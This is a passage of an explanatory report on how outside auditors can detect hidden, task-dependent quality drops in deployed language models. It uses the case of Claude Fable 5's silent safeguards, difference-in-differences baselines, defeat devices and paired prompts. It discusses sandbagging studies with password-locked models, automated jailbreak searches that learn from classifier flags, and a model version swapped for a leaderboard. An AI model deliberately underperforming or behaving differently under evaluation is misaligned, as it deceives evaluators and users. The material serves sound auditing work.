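# Detecting Task-Dependent Quality Differences in Deployed Language Models

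## Why a model's answers may be worse on some tasks

A large language model generates text a small piece at a time, computing at each step which piece is likely to come next. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run the strongest models on their own machines and sell access through apps or an API (an interface that lets a customer's own software send requests and receive answers). Customers get little besides the text, and nobody outside the company can inspect the model's internals, so customers have to trust that the model answering today's question about tax law is the one that answered yesterday's question about Python.

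Every deployed language model does better on some tasks than on others, mostly because some tasks are harder. But quality can also drop for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. A company may deliberately weaken answers on certain subjects, a fault may affect only one kind of request, or training may leave an unintended gap. A task effect is a difference in answer quality that comes from the type of task and is not explained by difficulty. Outside auditors, who can send prompts and read answers but cannot see the model's weights, logs or settings, have to detect task effects from the answers alone. How hard that is depends on what the system does between receiving a prompt and returning an answer.

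### The parts of a deployed service

A deployed model is a service with several parts, and each part can make the quality of the answers depend on the request.

A model may answer worse on some tasks because of its weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and normally stay fixed while customers use the model. Training data cover some subjects far better than others, so a model's abilities are uneven from the start. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that output quality varies by language. (A system card is the safety and capability document that a company publishes with a model.) Companies also shape the weights deliberately. Anthropic lists training the model to decline dangerous requests as one of Fable 5's layers of protection.

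The system prompt is text the model receives before the user's message, with instructions on tone, tools and safety. Users of an app usually don't see it. It can raise or lower quality on one type of task without affecting others. In June 2026, Anthropic found that its new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had, and largely fixed the problem by updating the system prompt of its app, claude.ai. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports that safety instructions in the app's system prompt also improved the handling of harmful requests. Developers who use the same model through the API write their own system prompts, so they don't automatically get these improvements.

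Sampling can also make answers worse. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the service draws one at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws unlikely tokens. The same prompt can therefore get a correct answer once and a wrong one the next time. Sampling affects long tasks more. If each step is right 99% of the time and a single mistake spoils the result, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99 to the tenth power) and a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. Models often correct their own mistakes, so the real decline is more gradual, but longer tasks still tend to fail more often. Other settings, such as how much the model reasons before it answers, also affect some tasks more than others. On Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine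 business, Fable 5 did best at "high" effort, not at "max" as Anthropic first reported.

Many services also run classifiers, separate programs that sort requests into categories and flag those on restricted subjects. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage check on Claude Opus 5, a model from the tier below Fable. On every request, a small detector, or probe, examines the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. A second model then judges whatever the probe flags. The check covers files, search results and stored memory as well as the user's message, so text the user never typed can trigger it. Anthropic describes two kinds of classifier mistake, flagging harmless content (false positives) and missing content the classifier should catch (false negatives). It says it launched Fable 5 with a deliberately broad biology classifier to avoid delaying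 the release.

In a fallback, the service passes a flagged request to a weaker model. At launch, Fable 5's apps did this automatically, sending flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and naming the model that answered. The API blocked flagged requests by default and returned a reason, but developers could opt in to a fallback. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 scores about as well as the unrestricted Mythos 5 on tasks that don't trigger its classifiers, and about as well as Opus 4.8 on tasks that do. Someone asking Fable 5 for exploit code is therefore in effect using a different model from someone asking it about contract law. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at the company, put the gap between the new model and Opus 4.8 at 10 to 20 points.

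That task effect is deliberate and disclosed, since the user sees a notice. In June 2026 Anthropic built a deliberate task effect that did not show users a notice.

### The silent safeguards of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 publicly on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners received, but different safeguards. The launch post listed three restricted areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). The post also promised that users would learn of every fallback. Section 1.5 of the system card, on page 13 of more than 300, described a fourth area that the post omitted. Anthropic has since rewritten the section, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a critical post from the day after the launch, reproduces the original in full.

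The company had put in place measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development". Its examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), the infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and the design of specialised chips. According to the card, "these safeguards will not be visible to the user." There would be no fallback, and Fable 5 would keep answering, but less well. Measures like these, which lower the quality of flagged answers without telling the user, are silent safeguards.

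Anthropic named three methods. In prompt modification, the service adds to or rewrites the request before the model processes it, for instance by inserting an instruction to keep the answer general. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the service adds to the model's activations to push the output towards or away from some trait. In parameter-efficient fine-tuning, engineers train a small set of parameters and leave nearly all the original weights unchanged. The service can then apply those parameters to flagged requests only. Fable 5 still writes the answer under all three methods, so a "Fable 5" label would be accurate, but users could not tell from it that one of the methods had been used.

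The company estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It also wrote that "Claude will still respond helpfully to user requests", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paragraph unless "helpfully" describes the manner of the answers rather than their substance.

Anthropic gave two reasons for limiting this work. It feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe that risk was. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical limit also affects people who would break those terms.

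Anthropic later explained its use of silent safeguards in a statement from its developer account, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). According to the statement, a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. An invisible one can have a narrower target, which let the company ship quickly with few false positives. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had suggested much the same reason. It noted that automated jailbreaks, which search for prompts that slip past a safeguard, need feedback on each attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had published one that refines its prompts according to whether the classifier flags them. Without a visible flag, such a search has little feedback to use. In a footnote, the post also asks why, if silent safeguards are more robust, Anthropic didn't use them against hackers,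 who are surely the greater danger. The time needed to build visible safeguards partly explains this, since Anthropic had doubled the staff working on misuse safeguards in the month before launch and may already have had visible ones ready for cybersecurity, but it does not explain why silence was acceptable in the fourth area.

The reaction was fast and mostly hostile. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected several critical responses. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, objected to losing access to the best tools "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy supported the charge that labs use safety talk to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, disputed the safety argument itself. He argued that the leading lab would keep using its best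 model for frontier research while restricting everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more unequal. Making the limit visible would weaken Lambert's objection, which is partly about secrecy, but not Howard's.

The objections most relevant to measuring quality from outside concern classifier errors. Anthropic's classifiers had repeatedly flagged harmless requests, and users' complaints had helped correct them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that users cannot complain about a false positive they cannot see, so the company loses that feedback and some of its incentive to fix the error. The safeguards' scope could also widen without anyone outside noticing. That scope was unclear from the start, because much research on making models safe is hard for a classifier to distinguish from research on making them better. Safety researchers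 could not tell whether the safeguards covered their work, and some hesitated to use the model at all.

Anthropic backed down on 10 June, a day after the launch. A spokesperson apologised and told reporters, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests on frontier model development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as in the other areas, and API users would get a reason for each refusal. The company warned that the change might lead to more false positives. It published a revised system card on 11 June, with a changelog recording the switch.

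Anthropic still places visible limits on this work. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1, lists a narrow set of frontier development tasks among those that trigger a fallback. As of September 2026, the company counts its classifier for these tasks among those with the lowest false positive rates. It has also extended the restriction to a model lower in its range. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the newer Opus 5.5 has similar classifiers and falls back to Opus 5, and "all fallbacks are transparent".

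Anthropic added a different kind of limit to Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that during training Anthropic held back the model's gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving language model architectures. The model performs roughly as well as Opus 5.5 in those skills, and Anthropic states that related abilities such as agentic coding did not suffer. Because the limit is in the weights, it applies to every user and works without a classifier, so there is no event that could trigger a notice. Anthropic disclosed the limit, but without that disclosure an outsider would see only that the model was unexpectedly mediocre in one area.

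### Why ordinary use could not settle the question

If a typical Fable 5 user got a poor answer on 9 June, while the silent policy was in force, a safeguard almost certainly didn't cause it. The safeguard affected 0.03% of requests. Suppose that ordinary answers fail one time in ten. Even if the safeguard ruined every answer it touched, it would account for only about 0.3% of all bad answers.

An engineer who builds training infrastructure has much more reason for the suspicion, but one bad answer is still weak evidence. Suppose the classifier has a 50% chance of flagging the engineer's request. Hard engineering requests often fail anyway, say 30% of the time, and a safeguard that leaves the answers plausible might raise that to 45%. By Bayes' rule, a failed answer then raises the probability that the safeguard was active from 50% to 60% ((0.5 × 0.45) / (0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.30)). These figures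 are invented, but in general, the less a safeguard raises the failure rate, the less a single failure reveals about whether it was active.

A poor answer could also have come from unlucky token sampling, a task beyond the model's ability, or some other change by the provider. Goldman notes that earlier in 2026, developers had complained that quiet changes to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, made it worse. Most users could not compare the answer with an unrestricted one, because only vetted partners had access to Mythos 5.

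A fallback to another model can be hard to detect from the quality of the work alone. One reader who commented on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had since seen a request fall back to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine learning preprint. The work was good, and the reader would not have known about the switch without the notice. Another commenter thought silence would fool ordinary people but not a well-funded adversary, who would study the pattern of answers for a few hours and learn to recognise sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tasks that a model could do better). A third doubted this, asking how someone who had never seen the model's full effort would know what was missing.

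Even without an unrestricted answer to the same request, a tester can compare answers to paired prompts, which set the same task and differ only in the feature that might trigger a safeguard. With enough pairs, a pattern can emerge that no single answer shows. To conclude from such a pattern that the task affects answer quality, the tester must establish four premises.

1. The two conditions, meaning the two sets of prompts, differ only in the feature under test. If the prompts about training a language model are also longer or harder than their partners, the gap may come from that.
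2. The gap is larger than chance would produce. Sampling alone will make one set of answers look somewhat better than the other.
3. The grader, whether a person or another language model, treats both conditions alike. A grader that marks one subject more strictly creates a gap that was never in the answers.
4. The service did not change during the test.

The last premise is easy to overlook, because a provider can change a service without changing its name. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. In August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic updated its own apps and platform on 6 August, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow. A tester who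 split biology prompts between Anthropic's platform and one of those clouds that week could have mistaken the effect of the update for a property of the model.

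## What counts as a task effect

Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of a tester's questions about tax law and 60% of the questions about training language models. The 20-point gap doesn't show a task effect by itself, because the questions about training models may be harder. The task effect is the difference between the model's 60% on those questions and the score it would have reached if difficulty were the only thing holding it back. No test measures that second score directly, so the tester has to estimate it.

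The tester has to measure difficulty by giving the same model the same task with one feature changed, by giving the tasks to a different model, or by giving them to the same service at a different time. If difficulty meant difficulty for the tested model, it would explain every quality gap between tasks, including one that a safeguard caused, and no gap could count as a task effect.

### Three baselines

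In a paired-prompt comparison, the model might look for the same bug in a data-loading script twice, once with comments that mention a language model and once with comments that mention a weather model. A quality gap that persists over many such pairs must come from the changed words. But some features can't be separated from the task. A question about scheduling a pretraining run has no equivalent on another subject. And if a classifier responds to the code and ignores the comments, both versions of the script get the same weakened answer, so the comparison shows no gap.

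For those tasks, the tester can give the same tax and training questions to a reference model and see how much worse it does on the training questions. This works for any task, but the tester has to make an assumption about how similar the two models are.

A before-and-after comparison uses the same tasks before and after a change in the service. If the weights stay the same, neither task difficulty nor training can explain a difference in the answers. The tester needs answers from before the change and has to know what changed. After Anthropic withdrew Fable 5's silent safeguards, for example, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8. A tester comparing answers to those requests from the two periods would have compared a weakened Fable 5 with a different model, not with Fable 5 at full strength. The method also misses any effect that has been there since launch.

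### Difference in differences

Economists have a standard method for combining two of these comparisons. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, explain it with Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which some states expanded and others did not. To estimate the effect on the share of people with insurance, a researcher takes the change in the expanding states and subtracts the change in the other states over the same period. For language models, the tested model takes the place of the expanding states, the reference model takes the place of the others, and the two periods become two task types:

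difference in differences = (tested model on ordinary tasks − tested model on suspect tasks) − (reference model on ordinary tasks − reference model on suspect tasks)

If the reference model scores 75% on tax questions and 65% on training questions, the result is (80 − 60) − (75 − 65) = 10 points. The reference model scores 10 points lower on the training questions, so the tester would have expected the tested model to fall from 80% to 70%. It falls to 60%, which leaves 10 points of its 20-point drop unexplained.

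The method assumes what economists call parallel trends. In the Medicaid case, this means coverage would have changed by the same amount in both groups of states if none had expanded the programme. Here, it means the gap between the two models' scores would be the same on every task if nothing were interfering with the tested model. The models don't need to be equally good, because an advantage that applies equally to every task cancels out. A reference model that scored 60% and 50% would give the same result.

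The ordinary tasks also have to be free of the effect. Economists make a similar assumption, that a policy has no effect before it starts. If a classifier wrongly flags some tax questions and lowers the tested model's score on them from 84% to 80%, the true loss on training questions is 14 points but the method measures 10. The reference model can cause the same kind of error. If its maker restricts the same subject and it would otherwise have scored 70% on the training questions, the true loss is 15 points.

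One objection is that companies train their models differently, so there is no reason to expect the same profile. Benchmark results partly support this. The research group Epoch AI calculated how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. These figures probably overstate how alike two current rivals are, because the data include old models that do badly on everything, which raises the correlations.

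Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one component, general ability, raises scores on every benchmark and accounts for about half the variation in them. A second, much smaller component raises scores on agentic tasks (work that a model carries out over many steps with tools) and lowers them on vision and very hard mathematics. The five models highest on this second component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. The component was only borderline significant, and the data predate the models now on sale, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents. A tester who compared one of those Claude models with GPT-5, using office work as the ordinary tasks and advanced mathematics as the suspect ones, could have found a sizeable "task effect" that came only from the two companies' different priorities.

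Economists usually check parallel trends by looking at the years before the policy. A tester can similarly run the calculation on task types that nobody suspects. Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often have too little statistical power to detect a real violation, and that going ahead only when the check finds no violation introduces its own bias. They describe a more cautious use of the same data, assuming that the violation in the case of interest is no larger than the largest one found elsewhere. If six unsuspected task types gave results between −7 and +7 points, up to 7 of the 10 unexplained points could be ordinary specialisation, and the tester could defend a task effect of about 3 points.

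The choice of reference model matters for the same reason. An earlier model from the same company probably has a profile closer to the tested model's, but it may have the same restriction. A rival's model is less likely to share a hidden safeguard but more likely to differ in training. The best reference would be an unrestricted copy of the tested model, as Mythos 5 was for Fable 5, if the tester could get one. Testing against several references shows how much the result depends on the choice.

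### Points or log-odds

So far the calculation has used percentage points. Suppose the tested model's success rate falls from 98% to 90% and the reference model's from 60% to 50%. In percentage points, the tested model seems to have done better than expected, because it lost fewer. But its failure rate rose fivefold, from 2% to 10%, while the reference model's rose by a quarter, from 40% to 50%.

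The log-odds scale reflects this. The odds of success are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, so a 98% pass rate gives odds of 49 and a 90% pass rate gives odds of 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| | Ordinary tasks | Suspect tasks | Fall in points | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 98% | 90% | 8 | 1.69 |
| Reference model | 60% | 50% | 10 | 0.41 |
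| Difference in differences | | | −2 | 1.29 |

Whether the tested model did better or worse than expected on the suspect tasks depends on the scale used to compare scores. Its expected score is 88% if models lose equal numbers of points on harder tasks, and 97% if they lose equal amounts of log-odds. Its actual score of 90% is better than the first and worse than the second. The four scores alone aren't enough to determine which scale is right. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) describes the same choice of scale for economic data.

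Differences in percentage points can be misleading near 0 and 100%. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023), a survey of these methods, gives an example in which the comparison group rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the other group starts at 0.7. Adding the same 0.6 to the second group predicts 1.3, which is impossible for a yes-or-no outcome. Log-odds avoid this problem because they always convert back to a value between 0 and 100%. They also fit how benchmark scores behave. Epoch AI links general ability to each benchmark score with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which log-odds change by a constant amount for each extra unit of ability.

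Log-odds don't solve the problem completely, because accuracy rises more steeply with ability on some benchmarks than on others. If a benchmark's accuracy curve runs from 0 to 100%, the log-odds equal a constant plus a slope times the model's ability. The difference in differences between two models on two benchmarks is then, up to sign, the difference in slopes times the difference in ability. Even if neither model has a safeguard, this is zero only if the slopes match or the models are equally able. So the tester should pick a reference model of similar ability. If both models score 80% on the ordinary tasks, the same model does better on the suspect tasks whether the tester compares percentages or log-odds.

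With grades from 1 to 10, whether there is a task effect can also depend on whether a step from 9 to 10 counts as much as a step from 5 to 6. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when this choice makes no difference. Applied to models, their result is that it doesn't matter if the two models have the same distribution of grades on each task type, if each model's distribution is the same across task types, or if the grades are a particular mixture of those two cases. None of these is likely for two companies' models and two subjects of unequal difficulty. Roth and Sant'Anna also show that relabelling pass/fail marks never matters, but log-odds transform the average pass rate, not the individual marks, so the choice between percentage points and log-odds still matters.

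No scale is obviously correct. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that capability scores rank models but don't show that equal steps in score are equal amounts of ability. A tester can at least calculate the result on both scales. In the tax example, the two scales nearly agree, with a prediction for the training questions of 71% using log-odds and 70% using points. When the two results have opposite signs, as in the table, the result is too fragile to support a claim of a task effect.

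Changing the scale won't fix a bad choice of tasks, either. Suppose a tester picks 100 tasks because the model solved them in June, when its true chance of solving each was 70%. The June score is 100% by selection, and a rerun in August will give about 70% even if the service hasn't changed. *Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity* (2026) makes the corresponding point about this drift back towards the average, that comparing two groups on a transformed scale can still give a biased answer when they start from different distributions of outcomes. The tester can avoid the problem by running the chosen tasks again in June and using only the second set of answers as the baseline.

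### Differences that resemble a task effect

In a user effect, quality depends on who seems to be asking. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) collects several examples. In one, by Hofmann and colleagues, language models assigned less prestigious jobs and harsher sentences when the text they read had features of African American English. A user effect can look like a task effect when different people ask different things. If an engineer at an AI company sends the training questions and a friend sends the tax questions, the tester can't tell whether the subject or the account caused the gap, so each account has to send both kinds of question.

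Drift is a change in the whole service over time. A tester who sends all the ordinary tasks on Monday and all the suspect tasks on Friday will record any general decline between those days as a task effect. Sending the two kinds in random order avoids this.

A visible refusal is a difference in what the service will do, so it needs to be counted separately from poor answers. Suppose the model refuses 25 of 100 suspect prompts and answers 60 of the other 75 correctly. If refusals count as failures, the score is 60%, 20 points below the tax score. If the tester leaves them out, the score is 80% and there is no gap. Both scores are valid, but the first measures how often a prompt gets a correct answer, and the second measures how often the model is correct when it answers. A tester looking for hidden weakening usually wants the second. But if a classifier blocks mostly the hardest prompts, the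 remaining ones are easier than the original set, and the 80% may hide a real loss of quality.

A model can do worse on a task because its training data contained few similar examples. For instance, a model that writes good Python may write poor code in a rarely used language, whatever the program is for. To separate this weakness from a task effect, a tester can choose comparison tasks that are about as unusual as the suspect ones. If a quality gap remains, unfamiliarity is a less likely explanation, although outsiders can only guess how often something appeared in the training data.

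Sandbagging is a possible cause of a task effect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) studied it using a simpler stand-in, models trained to do worse unless a password appeared in the prompt. The password let the researchers prove that the models could do better. A model counted as sandbagging if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one evaluation, and the difference was statistically significant on 100 samples. Users of a commercial model have no such password, so a low score could also mean that the model can't do the task. By the paper's standard, Fable 5.2's weaker AI-development skills are not sandbagging if Anthropic's training really did prevent gains in those skills, though they could still appear as a task effect when the model is compared with a reference model. A model that sandbagged equally on every test would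 show no gap between task types.

### Ferrara's test for a defeat device

Some task effects are also attempts to look better in testing than in use. Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, calls the general pattern a defeat device, a term from vehicle-emissions law that became widely known through the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

The study that exposed Volkswagen used two of the baselines described above. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) used on-board equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on five Californian routes. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens. The same two cars stayed under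 the limit on rollers in a regulator's laboratory, so the difference came from the conditions and not from the choice of car. The third car, which served as a reference, met the limit except on the hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. Evidently it was hard for even a clean diesel to meet the limit on hills, but not on motorways or city streets. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, noted that a result like this, from a BMW, meant that meeting the limit was technically feasible.

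Thompson and colleagues measured the gap but did not explain it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later found the cause, which was software that recognised the official test. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the agency's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* states that the cars ran their full emission controls only during the test and emitted up to 40 times the limit in normal driving.

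Ferrara turns this into three conditions for an AI system, all of which it must meet:

1. Discriminator: some measurable property of the input is more common in evaluation than in ordinary use, or less common.
2. Concealed swap: the model's output changes systematically with that property, and neither the model nor its operator has declared this.
3. Gap: on the evaluation's stated criterion, the model does better in evaluation than in use.

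The definition deliberately leaves out intent, so it covers behaviour that emerges in training as well as behaviour that someone installs. For example, a model that memorised a benchmark's answers shows a task effect even if nobody intended it to memorise them.

A declared safety filter is hard to classify because it changes the service by subject, as a hidden one does. Ferrara does not count it as a defeat device, because the operator has announced the trigger, and the evaluators and the operator both want the model to refuse. It can still cause a task effect, since a biologist gets a worse answer when the filter sends a harmless request to a weaker model. A defeat device can also occur without a task effect. In 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick to the LMArena leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second, and released a different version to the public. Ferrara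 counts this as a defeat device, but the difference depended on where people used the model, not on their task.

Partial disclosure, as with Fable 5's silent safeguards, is harder to classify. Ferrara's second condition, read literally, is not met, because the operator had declared the trigger in the system card. But a user who had not read page 13 was in the same position as if the operator had not declared it. The size of the quality gap depends on which requests the tester averages over. It would be negligible across all traffic, because the safeguards affected so few requests, but it could be large among requests about frontier model development.

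Disclosing a device doesn't exempt it from the current definition of a defeat device for heavy-duty vehicles, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 86.004-2 Definitions*. The definition covers any auxiliary device that makes the emission controls less effective in conditions to be expected in normal driving, unless an exception applies, such as protecting the vehicle from damage or accident. It doesn't require the device to detect a test or be concealed, although an earlier rule for nonroad engines, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defeat devices* (1996), did refer to a device that "senses operation outside normal emission test conditions". Applying the current approach to AI would mean judging whether a declared filter is justified, which Ferrara's test doesn't do. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires the manufacturer of a vehicle under investigation to show that its design doesn't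 weaken emission controls in this way, while an outside auditor of a language model has to build the case from the model's answers.

Ferrara argues that sandbagging meets the third condition, even though a sandbagging model performs worse in the evaluation, because a low score is the passing one in a test for dangerous abilities. The model satisfies the stated criterion but defeats the test's purpose, which is to measure the ability accurately. This argument works, but it requires the tester to fix the criterion in advance. If the criterion were "gets the right answer", the same behaviour would have a negative gap and fall outside the definition.

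The formal conditions fail to exclude ordinary weakness on unfamiliar input. Ferrara excludes it because no property of the input triggers the change, but the conditions require only some measurable property, and the language of the prompt is one. If a benchmark is in English and users write in Swahili, the language differs between evaluation and use, quality changes with it, the operator may not have mentioned it, and the evaluation score is higher. A model that merely saw too little Swahili in training therefore meets all three conditions. Because the conditions compare different inputs, they can't distinguish a change triggered by the input from a weakness. Requiring the task to stay the same while only the suspected trigger changes would rule out many such cases, though not this one, because understanding Swahili is part of the task. The requirement would work for triggers such as a test-like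 format or a mention of the user's employer, which a tester can add or remove without making the task harder.

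## Building pairs of prompts

Paired prompts are the most direct way to establish that the two conditions differ only in the feature under test. But changing a few words can also change the prompt's length, its tone and the kind of answer it seems to call for, any of which can affect the answer's quality.

### Writing a pair

Suppose a tester suspects that a model gives worse coding help to people who train language models. The tester first chooses a task, such as fixing the bug in a 200-line script that loads data. The success criterion might be that the corrected script passes a set of automated tests the model never sees. The tester has to choose this criterion before reading any answers. Trying 20 criteria afterwards, each with a 5% chance of showing a "significant" gap when no real gap exists, would produce one false gap on average.

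Next, the tester changes one feature. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for checking whether models treat social groups alike, requires the versions of a prompt to be byte-identical except for one marked value. In the script, the marked value could be the project name in the opening comment, "language model pretraining" in one version and "weather forecasting" in the other. The protocol also requires a reviewer to read the request without the marked value and be certain that a well-behaved model would answer it. Otherwise a refusal might be the right response to the request rather than an effect of the feature.

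Some features can't be varied by swapping a word. To make the user seem dishonest, the tester has to add a sentence, and the other version then needs a sentence of the same length and tone. Both sentences should also suggest that the user wants the same level of detail. A user who mentions a meeting in ten minutes will probably get a shorter answer than one who is preparing a lecture, and a grader that rewards thoroughness will score the shorter answer lower.

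### Placebo edits

Even in a well-matched pair, any change to the prompt may be enough to cause the gap. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy et al., 2026) tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. The model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when the patient's gender was swapped, and 14.1% of the time when the gender stayed the same and one sentence was paraphrased. The first figure alone would therefore overstate the model's sensitivity to gender.

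The paraphrase is a placebo edit, a change of the same size and style as the tested one that should not affect quality. For the data-loading script, a placebo pair could swap "weather forecasting" for "crop forecasting". If quality differs as much between these two prompts as between the weather and language-model prompts, the tester has no evidence that the subject of language models affects quality.

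The placebo has to match the tested edit in size. As Yang and colleagues increased the share of paraphrased tokens in medical prompts from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to one yes-or-no question rose from 6% to 14%. A placebo that changes much more text than the tested edit can therefore make the edit look harmless, while one that changes much less can make it look harmful. To match the sizes, they measured the share of tokens the tested edit changes, then asked a language model for a paraphrase that changes about the same share. They also tried a simpler placebo, which adds a fixed irrelevant sentence, such as a mention that a family member came along to the appointment.

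Many published effects became much weaker when tested against a placebo. Yang and colleagues repeated an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical triage by language models. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, all for one style edit (more expressive language) on the smaller of two models. Comparing the edits only with the model's own random variation would not have been enough. That comparison showed an effect in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but 12 of the 14 effects disappeared when the edits were compared with a paraphrase.

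Although this test is strict, it can still detect differences. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time, far more often than after a paraphrase. The method also detected a small, consistent gender bias when models sorted biographies into professors and nurses. However, the triage experiment used only 100 patient descriptions, and a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning of a medical text, which makes the test too strict. The experiment's null results therefore mean only that the effect of gender was indistinguishable from that of rewording, and gender may still have had an effect.

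Yang and colleagues' most sensitive measures use the probability the model assigns to each answer, which is not available for closed models such as Claude. An outside auditor who sees only the final answers will need more pairs to detect the same effect. The auditor should also compare average scores, because the share of changed answers counts improvements as well as losses. For example, a paraphrase that changes 14.1% of 919 answers changes about 130. If each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the total score typically moves by only about 11 questions, or 1.2 percentage points. An edit that changed just 40 answers, all from right to wrong, would be much stronger evidence of a quality loss.

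The tester can also check whether the placebo is neutral. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) checked sentences added to statistics questions by sampling 30 answers to each original question and 30 to each edited one from 26 models. The difference in the number of correct answers centred near zero for every model, which suggests no systematic bias, although a particular sentence could still help or hurt. A tester can run the same check on an openly available model on their own computer, where no provider can interfere.

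### Several wordings, in random order

A prompt can convey a feature such as "the user works on language models" in several ways. The user can state it, a file name can imply it, or a code comment can mention it. Yang and colleagues therefore call every edit that introduces such a feature a compound treatment, because it combines the feature with the particular words that express it. Matching cannot remove this problem, but a tester can write several paraphrases of each version and examine their results separately. Suppose five wordings change the score by −8, 0, +1, −1 and 0 points. The average is −1.6, but it comes almost entirely from one wording. Changes of −2, −1, −2, −1 and −2 have the same average and are much better evidence that the feature itself matters.

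Each wording should go to the model more than once. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested language models that grade text by sending each item under two wordings, twice each. They could then subtract the model's disagreement with itself on the same wording from its disagreement across wordings. This correction works badly for erratic models. When a model often contradicts itself on the same wording, a new wording can't lower its agreement much further and so seems to have almost no effect. *JudgeSense* does not interpret results where the model agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

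Every prompt should start a new conversation, so that the model can't reuse its answer to one version when it answers the other. The tester should also send the prompts in random order, because drift can occur even within one experiment. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) found a tiny but statistically clear trend with generation order in a long run, probably caused by hardware state or numerical precision, and recommends shuffling prompts.

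Format failures can also vary over time and between conditions. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes 248,400 calls in which language models read a start-up pitch with a founder profile and decided how much to invest. Only 251 responses broke the required format, but for one model they clustered in particular conditions and at particular hours. Dropping them would have removed mostly later calls and calls about founders with minority names or without elite backgrounds, biasing the estimate upwards. The researchers instead recovered all 251 with a fixed rule for rereading the text. Random order spreads the effect of a bad hour over both versions of a prompt. It also justifies the randomization test, which shuffles the condition labels to measure how large a gap arises by chance.

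### Malicious users and medical advice

In 2026, researchers studying sandbagging used matched pairs to test whether models quietly give worse answers to people who seem malicious. They took 494 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of requests for medical advice. Each prompt comes with a list of criteria, such as recommending the right drug, that are worth positive or negative points. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum.

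The researchers generated two paraphrases of each prompt. Both asked the same medical question, but one implied that the user was doing something wrong. In one pair, the user's 76-year-old husband has woken up slurring his words. The malicious user noticed this while sorting fake receipts for charity donations they had been pocketing, while the ordinary user was sorting pledge receipts for a charity drive. The two versions are about equally long and chatty. The malicious details also vary from prompt to prompt, so a single odd phrase is unlikely to explain the average result.

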